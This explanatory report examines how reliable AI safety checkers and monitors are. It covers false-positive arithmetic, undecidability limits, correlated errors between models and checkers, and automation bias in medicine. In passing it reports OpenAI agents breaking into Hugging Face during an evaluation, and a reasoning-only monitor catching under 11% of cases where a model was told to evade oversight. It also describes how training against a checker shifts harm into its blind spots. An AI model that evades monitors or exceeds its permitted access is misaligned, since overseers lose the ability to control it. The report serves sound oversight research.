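SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides the clearest outside evidence that a checker can make up for failures in a model's training. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release on 17 November. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused the task. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark even without the classifiers.

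This is a single benchmark, and it gives no false-positive rate. But the comparison is unusually clean because SecureBio tested the same underlying model with and without the safeguards. An inspector who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong, even though one of its two layers of protection was barely working. China requires assessors to test the model's raw output, which would be better suited to finding such a fault.

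In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. This evidence is weaker than SecureBio's because OpenAI tested its own safeguards and already knew what the attack looked like.

Another problem is that many checkers that monitor agents rely on the model's written reasoning. According to Forkast, a trade news site, a monitor that read only GPT-6 Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when testers had told the model to evade oversight. Forkast links this to Astra's design, which leaves internal traces much less legible than its predecessor's. OpenAI's deployed monitor also reads the agent's actions, and most users' agents aren't told to hide anything, so the figure doesn't show how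 often that monitor misses problems. Still, it suggests that a law should not accept a monitor that reads only the written reasoning.

Monitors that read the model's activations could fill this gap, but they are less mature. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work with nearer-term uses, partly because it worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The company's Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

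The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with efficacy and limits that are "poorly understood". A law that required one of these techniques today could tie companies to a method that its own developers expect to replace.

Most accuracy figures for general-purpose guard models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and answers that people or models have labelled safe or unsafe. Lek and colleagues compared their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones on seven benchmarks they had not used in training. LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 score, a measure that combines recall and precision, and wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They also measured calibration, or whether verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The average gap between confidence and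 accuracy was about 9 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 14 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

The researchers built one of the ranked checkers, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. They also used LLaDA-Guard to find and rewrite the risky parts of unsafe prompts, which made 60.7% of the prompts safe on average. At that rate, a service that rewrites unsafe content would still need to block about 39% of it.

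A checker's precision on a benchmark is also a poor predictor of its precision in use, because benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of unsafe examples than live traffic probably does.

### What happens with a billion outputs

Suppose a service produces one billion outputs, and 10,000 of them (one in 100,000) are forbidden. Its checker misses 5% of the forbidden outputs. The table shows the results for two false-positive rates.

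| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outputs caught | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Forbidden outputs missed | 500 | 500 |
| Permitted outputs flagged | 999,990 | 99,999 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.7% |

With the higher false-positive rate, the checker flags about 105 permitted outputs for every forbidden one it catches. Catching the remaining 500 forbidden outputs would only raise precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

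Anthropic's figures suggest that no one is close to that. A system that refuses 0.05% of queries would refuse 500,000 in a billion. If only 10,000 of the billion were forbidden, or one in 100,000, then at most 2% of the refusals could be correct, even if the system caught every forbidden query. The true rate of weapons-related requests might be higher or lower, but it would have to be 25 times higher before half of the refusals could be correct.

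Whether this matters depends on what the service does with a flagged output. Blocking an answer by mistake usually does little harm, because the user can rephrase the question or get an answer from a weaker model, as happens by default in Anthropic's apps. If the forbidden output could help someone build a biological weapon, 105 mistaken blocks for each correct one may be acceptable. The same ratio would be much harder to defend for a checker that looks for rude language.

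Penalizing users requires much higher precision than blocking outputs. If a service reported every flagged user to the police, more than 99 in 100 reports would concern someone who had done nothing forbidden. China's standard reserves measures such as suspension for users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, which should protect most people whom a checker flags once by accident. But a service could still suspend a toxicologist whose ordinary work sets off the same false alarm every day.

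Human review of every flag quickly becomes unmanageable. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag and the billion outputs come in a single day, then at the 0.1% false-positive rate the company would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight-hour days, and each would find about two forbidden outputs a day. At 0.01%, it would need about 460 reviewers. Banks have struggled with similar ratios for years when monitoring customers' transactions. A law that required a person to examine every flag would give companies a strong reason to raise the threshold until they could afford to review the flags, and the checker would miss more forbidden outputs.

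A second checker can reduce the number of flagged outputs. Suppose it reads only the outputs the first checker flagged, again misses 5% of the forbidden ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones. At the higher false-positive rate, about 19,000 flags would remain, and 47% of them would be correct. Together, the checkers would catch 9,025 of the 10,000 forbidden outputs, so the miss rate would nearly double to about 10%. This calculation assumes that the two checkers' errors are unrelated, which is often untrue when they have similar training.

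OpenAI uses several such stages to check how its own staff and systems use its models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a response from people, whose time is scarce.

The company can't easily count the 500 missed outputs, because they are mixed in with almost a billion permitted outputs that the checker let through. Only about one in two million of the outputs let through is forbidden, so auditors who read a million of them at random would most likely find none. A regulator could measure the false-positive rate on live traffic fairly easily by examining a sample of flags. To estimate the miss rate, it would have to rely on prepared tests, user reports, or a more thorough checker that rechecks part of the traffic later.

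### Why no checker can enforce every rule perfectly

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error, but for some rules it can't eliminate both. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states exactly when a perfect checker is possible. In the paper, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard is any computer program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

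A policy is decidable if a program can always determine in finite time whether the policy forbids a given text. The theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite string of characters. Such a model can have an exact guard when the policy is decidable, but not otherwise. With an undecidable policy, any guard will misjudge infinitely many outputs, so one that never lets a forbidden output through has to block an infinite number of permitted ones.

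If a program can decide the policy, that program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. The guard's verdict is only guaranteed for outputs that the model can produce in response to the given prompt, so they first need a prompt that can produce the text. A program can find one by trying every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces the text. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the prompt and the text to the guard and returns the guard's verdict. This procedure works for any text, so it decides the policy. An undecidable policy therefore can't have an exact guard.

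If a policy is undecidable, any guard for it must make infinitely many errors. If a guard made only a finite number, a programmer could add a list of those cases with the correct answers, and the corrected program would decide the policy, which is impossible.

Some rules that a legislator might want, such as a ban on programs that delete a user's files, are undecidable in general, meaning that no checker can apply them correctly in every case. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A script could run a long calculation and delete the files only when the calculation finishes. A checker that could always determine whether such scripts delete files could therefore also determine whether every calculation stops. Amer and colleagues use Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof to show that a policy forbidding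 every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable.

Other rules are decidable, such as a ban on listed phrases or a requirement that a legal brief cite only cases in a given database, since a verifier can look up each citation. Whether a cited case supports the argument is a much harder question, and the law would have to define "supports" precisely before anyone could ask whether the question is decidable.

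The theorem has less practical force than its title suggests, and Amer and colleagues are careful to state its limits. Real services cap the length of an output, so the number of possible outputs is finite, though enormous. Any finite set is decidable because a program could in principle contain the complete list. An exact guard therefore exists for every such service, but no general method can construct it for every length limit, and a particular guard might be far too large to build.

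The theorem is also about how many strings a guard gets wrong, not how often they occur. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many outputs that nobody ever sees. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any tolerance, however small, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than the tolerance. It uses a finite list of outputs that covers almost all actual use, passes the permitted ones on that list, and blocks everything else. So the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate and can't be used to argue that checkers are ineffective. Measurements such as Anthropic's matter far more for that question.

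Checks on actions can avoid the problem. A monitor can stop a script when it issues the command to delete a database, even though no guard can read every possible script and determine whether it will do so. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if someone has specified the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one before it takes effect. The monitor for Astra does not meet the last condition, since OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor steps in. The method also doesn't help when the harm is in the content of a message, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

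Amer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not absolutely ban AI systems from producing a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend that a rule instead state which errors are allowed, at what rate, under what pattern of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. This recommendation is about good rule-making and is not part of their proof. Its main advantage is that it makes public a trade-off that exists anyway. Under an absolute ban, someone still chooses a threshold, but that person is probably an engineer at the company, and the public never learns what the threshold is.

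A rule that set only an average miss rate wouldn't limit the damage from deliberate misuse, even if that rate were low. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, who succeeds half the time and causes at least $10 million of harm with each success. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use (one millionth × ½ × $10 million), however accurate the checker is for everyone else.

Amer and colleagues also want the rule to count the harm from blocking. A checker may withhold a warning, a remedy or information someone needs to find a security flaw, so they reject the assumption that blocking more is always safer. Their examples are hypothetical, and they give no evidence of how often this happens. But a law that limited only misses would let companies ignore this harm. The Chinese standard does limit refusals in tests of the model itself, though it sets no such limit for the filters.

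By this test, the recital to the EU's nudification ban is better drafted than Connecticut's rule about what a bot is "capable of", because the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in prohibited output. But neither law states an acceptable error rate, so courts and regulators will have to decide how many errors to allow.

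## Do AI checkers miss the same things as the models they check?

A checker reduces harm because a forbidden output reaches the user only if the model produces it and the checker misses it. The share of outputs that are forbidden and get through is therefore the share that are forbidden multiplied by the checker's miss rate on those outputs. If 1% of a model's outputs are forbidden and the checker misses 5% of them, 0.05% of all outputs are forbidden ones that get through. If the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the model and so misses 25% of the forbidden outputs, the figure is 0.25%, five times as high.

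A checker's published miss rate usually comes from a fixed set of test cases, not from the errors of the model it will guard. Its miss rate on those errors is higher if the failures are correlated, meaning that the model and the checker fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Developers such as OpenAI train some checkers separately to prevent this, but that often isn't enough. In two tests from late 2026, AI checkers that missed roughly one in ten forbidden cases overall missed about half of the cases that another AI checker had missed. Few studies test a checker on the errors of the model it guards, and their results are more mixed.

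### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some ran two or more separately written versions of a program side by side and compared the results, as in the flap controls of the Airbus A310. The method assumes that programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference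 program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited numerical precision.

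Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original experiment tested one small program. From it, the researchers concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, but not that the method is useless.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

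A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programs fail together even when their authors never meet. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on x. This number measures how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

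joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If a model and its checker failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the square of their mean failure probability. Any variation in difficulty across inputs raises the joint failure rate above this by the variance of that probability.

Suppose that two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. Now suppose that all the failures fall in a hard tenth of the inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both then fail on 1% of that tenth, which is 0.1% of all inputs and ten times the earlier figure. This 0.1% is the sum of the squared mean failure rate (0.01%) and the variance in failure rate across inputs (0.09%).

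The same reasoning shows when voting backfires. On an input that most programs get wrong, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

A model and its checker do different jobs, so different inputs may be hard for each. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between the two kinds of difficulty. It is positive if the checker tends to do worse on the outputs that the model gets wrong, zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative if the checker is at its best where the model is at its worst. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts. Whether a particular checker adds much protection therefore has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the mathematics alone.

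### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so the study uses only multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly.

On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but more accurate models shared more of their errors even after accounting for company and architecture.

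Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the cause of a shared error matters little to a user the checker fails to protect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a finer measure called CAPA. It uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer to work out how often two models would agree, c_obs. It then works out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp, and computes

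CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means that two models are no more alike than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Correcting for chance matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. By this measure too, the mistakes of popular models grew more similar as the models became more capable.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probability estimates on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The models' correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers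 they had probably seen in training.

The figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two models each give a reasonable 60% chance to something that doesn't happen, they have the same large error. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

These three studies mostly used models that are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with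 each other.

A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above about 1.8, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

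*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and their majority vote was no more accurate than the best single model. More sophisticated vote counting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

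Models also often make the same mistakes on legal and medical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98% of questions, but a vote among them was right on 84%, less than the best single model's 91%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models (2026)* found that groups of three models were unanimous in many of their high-risk errors on medical questions.

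### AI judges favour answers like their own

A checker built on a language model could also be too lenient towards outputs that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues tested this by having 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models, some from the same families as the models they were judging, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

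All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Accuracy explains part of the general pattern, because strong models tend to resemble strong judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

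That control is important because, as *Who Judges Matters (2026)* notes, better answers can look like favouritism in a simple comparison. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias (2026)*, every judge that read images as well as text also favoured its own outputs.

A checker's preference for outputs similar to its own does the most damage when those outputs are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that relies on its own answers overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the study closest to the situation of a model and its checker, had models check solutions written by themselves, by models of the same family and by models of other families. The checkers tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models of the same family. The more a checker's own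 solutions resembled those of the model it checked, the more wrong solutions it accepted.

A company that uses the same model to write and check its outputs would therefore probably get less protection than the checker's test scores suggest, at least when the checker has to judge whether an answer is correct.

### How far this carries over to safety checkers

Most of these studies concern exam questions or the choice between two answers. A safety classifier has a simpler task and is often trained on data made for that task. It compares the output with a written policy rather than with its own answer. But it may face attackers who search for outputs it will miss, and none of these studies included such attackers.

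The results for safety judgments are similar, though. Hossain and colleagues repeated their test on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. The correlation between the three frontier models' errors was 0.60, slightly higher than before. On average, the models were right only 71% of the time.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested dedicated safety classifiers on responses that people had labelled as harmful. Jev, a commercial checker that returns only the probability that a text is harmful, rated 30 of 267 such responses safe with at least 93% confidence. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, missed 15 of those 30, compared with about three expected if its errors were independent of Jev's. WildGuard, another open classifier, missed 16.

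Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checkers on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The checkers should have blocked 560 of these actions. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. Yang also paired Opus with a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action. That pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent misses.

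Readers can use these results to compare a checker's overall miss rate with its miss rate on the cases that matter, which are those the previous check missed.

| First checker | Second checker | Second checker's miss rate on all forbidden cases | Its miss rate on those the first checker missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Llama Guard 3 (Lee and colleagues) | 11% | 50% |
| Jev | WildGuard (Lee and colleagues) | 12% | 53% |
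| Claude Opus | Claude Haiku (Yang) | 11% | 49% |
| Claude Opus | Pattern rules (Yang) | 13% | 12% |

For two AI checkers, the miss rate rises four- to fivefold, about as much as in the example at the start of this section. The samples are small (30 missed responses in one study and 59 missed actions in the other), so the exact percentages could easily shift, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

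AI checkers share some blind spots but not all. *Who Judges the Judges? (2026)*, a Chinese-language benchmark, found that all seven safety judges it tested missed most unsafe acrostics, texts that hide a message in the first characters of their lines. Other failures were specific to one judge, so a second judge could catch them.

It is still unclear why AI checkers fail together. If the cause is that some cases are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, a different vendor's checker will struggle with them too. If the cause is similar training, different training should help. Yang tried to separate the two and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the measure of difficulty. Yang concluded that the data can't settle the question.

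### Training a model against its checker

Developers can also create shared blind spots. If the law requires a checker, an obvious way to reduce blocked answers is to train the main model until its answers pass. Lee and colleagues trained two small open-weight models this way, rewarding them for responses that Jev rated as harmless.

In one version, the training cut the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark from 29% to at most 3%. Jev also confidently passed less harmful output in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although in four of them the drop was too small to rule out chance. In most runs, however, the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so a growing share of the remaining harm was in its blind spot.

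Suppose that a model produces 100 bad outputs, of which the checker catches 90 and misses 10. After training against the checker, the model might produce only 15, of which the checker catches 10 and misses 5. The user is better off, because 5 bad outputs get through instead of 10. But the checker's miss rate on this model has risen from 10% to 33%, and a regulator who relied on the old test would not notice.

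The form of the reward also matters. When the researchers replaced Jev's probability with a plain pass or fail, the Llama model produced more harmful output in the checker's blind spot in both runs. A mandate that rewards companies only for passing a checker could encourage the same shift towards undetected harm on a larger scale, although nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

### When every company uses the same checker

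A mandate could also make different companies miss the same errors. If a law certified one checker, or courts came to treat one as the safe choice, many companies would probably adopt it and share its gaps. No current law names an approved product, so this is a forecast.

Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. In Spiro's summary, institutions that share a model also share its errors, and so lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Kim and colleagues cite the same work for the point that employers can be worse off when they all use the same hiring algorithm.

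Kim and colleagues simulated such a job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If all firms used the same model, three quarters of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants by lottery. Some of that 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. Kim and colleagues also cite work arguing that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers get more to choose from.

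The clearest parallel for AI checkers is wrongful blocking. A toxicologist whose questions set off one company's checker can now switch to another service. If only one checker were approved, every service would block those questions.

Using the same checker across services can make misuse harder or easier. Suppose that ten services each use a checker that misses 5% of forbidden requests, and someone sends the same request to all ten. If the checkers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one service answers is about 40%. If all ten use the same checker, the chance is 5%. A shared checker therefore protects better against a person who needs a single answer and tries every service. But skilled attackers then have only one checker to defeat, and a method that works on one service will work on all ten until the vendor fixes it.

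This argument also assumes that the alternative is real variety. If ten companies' checkers were as correlated as the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the ten together would be worth fewer than two independent checkers. Official testing could make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

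### Narrower tasks, other data, rules and people

Supporters of checkers can reply that a checker only has to recognise forbidden content, while the main model has to be helpful on any subject. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports this, since the production safeguards stopped a kind of request that an early version of the model rarely refused by itself.

This reply is strongest when the main model could detect the harm but produces it anyway, for example after a jailbreak. It is much weaker when the model has the facts wrong. If 87% of wrong answers on Colombian law match, a checker built on a similar model will probably approve a false statement of the law. A verifier that looks up the statute doesn't depend on what any model learned in training.

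Different training data should also help, but a different supplier is a poor guide to how different two models are. Yang found no clear advantage in combining judges from different vendors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus together missed 4.8% of the actions that they should have blocked, where independence predicts about 1.1%. (These figures count a referral to a human as a miss.)

Errors overlapped less between models of different strength. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models and small open-weight models had an error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak checkers can add little even when their errors are largely independent. The small models were much less accurate, and on the general benchmark a vote among the three best frontier models was 93% accurate, against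 92% for the mixed group.

A developer could also measure the difference between models directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the outputs of 38 models, as a computer does to make a zip file. If two models' texts compress well together, the texts share many patterns. On ten separate benchmarks, the most dissimilar pairs showed about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. The relationship is fairly weak for any individual pair, and even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than chance. The method needs only the models' outputs, so an outsider could use it on models whose internals are secret.

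Rules have the best evidence of independence. Yang added the pattern rules to each of the four possible panels of three AI judges. In total, the rules caught 86 actions that the panels had missed, whereas adding the fourth judge instead caught 22. When a referral to a human counted as a catch, the rules added 31 catches and the fourth judge added 21. Yang also tried an expanded set of rules that missed 20% fewer actions when tested alone. The extra rules added nothing to the panels, because the judges already caught everything new that they found. A regulator therefore can't tell from a checker's certified accuracy how much it adds to a particular system.

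But rules only catch what the people who wrote them anticipated. They missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they weren't written for. On risky code collected by another team, both the rules and the judges missed most cases, and their failures were noticeably correlated. Yang's test also had no attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

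People make more varied mistakes than models do. In Kohli's study, the human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models' votes. People can also see harm that AI checkers overlook. Lee and colleagues had two annotators read a sample of outputs from late in training. The annotators found ten harmful outputs that Jev had confidently passed, and no other AI judge, including frontier models, caught more than one of the ten. That comparison favours people because it includes only harm that the annotators noticed.

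Human judgment isn't fully independent of AI either. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters erred on much the same topics as the models later did, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics. A more practical problem is that reviewers who read only flagged outputs never see the failures that the model and its checker both miss. Reading unflagged outputs at random usually won't find many either, because forbidden outputs are too rare among them.

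## Do required checks breed false assurance? The record in medicine

A checker creates false assurance when reviewers or users trust it more than its performance justifies and become less careful. Doctors have worked with automated checks on prescriptions and breast X-rays for decades, and researchers have measured how doctors respond to them. In one experiment, medical students missed more prescribing errors when a check failed than when they had no check. But a check that usually works can still prevent far more errors than it causes. In a large Swedish trial, newer software improved breast cancer screening.

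A required check can protect people less than expected in three ways. People may defer to it and stop looking for themselves (automation bias). They may see so many alarms that they stop responding (alert fatigue). Or firms may spend less on other safeguards once they pass the required test. Experiments have repeatedly demonstrated automation bias. Hospital records show that doctors dismiss most alerts of certain kinds, but can't show how many of those dismissals were mistakes. The idea that firms cut back is mostly conjecture, because these studies observe clinicians, not manufacturers.

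### What happens when a check fails

Electronic prescribing software can warn a doctor about a dangerous drug or dose. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested what people do when the warning fails to appear. In the study, 120 Australian medical students each prescribed for nine fictional patients, and every patient's list of medicines contained one dangerous prescription. The software gave no warnings for three of the patients, correctly flagged the dangerous prescription for another three, and flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one for the last three.

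| What the software did | Cases in which students missed the dangerous prescription | Cases in which students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Flagged the dangerous prescription | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed it and flagged a safe medicine | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them in a drug reference built into the system. Most of the students evidently either didn't check or checked and still missed the problem.

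These figures give a rough idea of how good a check has to be. If it catches a share c of the dangerous prescriptions, the students' own miss rate would be

0.083c + 0.778(1 − c).

This is lower than the 49.1% they missed without any checking as long as c is above about 41%. With a check that catches 90%, they would miss about 15%, compared with about 12% if they had stayed as careful as they were without the software. False assurance would therefore reduce a possible improvement of 37 percentage points by about 3.

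The estimate leaves out the harm from withholding safe medicines. It also depends on people trusting a check that fails one time in ten no more than these students trusted one that failed half the time, and they may trust it more. But the false alarm may have convinced some students that they had already found the problem, so a check that missed the danger without raising a false alarm might have misled fewer of them.

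Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. According to the review, these figures shouldn't be applied directly to practice, because the AI product was simulated.

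Training doctors to use AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

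The trial shows that flawed AI advice can mislead users even when they are free to ignore it and have learned why they sometimes should. It can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without AI. Nor can it show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

Doctors may defer less in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, compared notes by doctors whose patients had used an AI chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients hadn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt what the chatbot had written. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the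 doctors would have written anyway. Unlike the experiments, this analysis didn't test how doctors respond to planted errors.

### How American clinics adopted software that didn't help

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether any of them needs further examination. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists still used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Congress then required Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover the software, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

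Nobody had to buy the software, but insurers' payments for its use had much the same effect as a mandate. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year, with Medicare paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20.

The early evidence came mainly from tests on selected images. In 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported a test in which 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that was found only after the screening. With the detection software, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, and recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. But about one woman in four in this test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary American screening.

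The benefit was much harder to find in practice. An analysis published in 2007 covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the software during that time. After they did, their false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Their miss rate fell from 19.6% to 16.0%, but this could easily have been chance, because only 156 women with cancer had been screened with the software. They found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after it. The software led to an estimated 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer it found.

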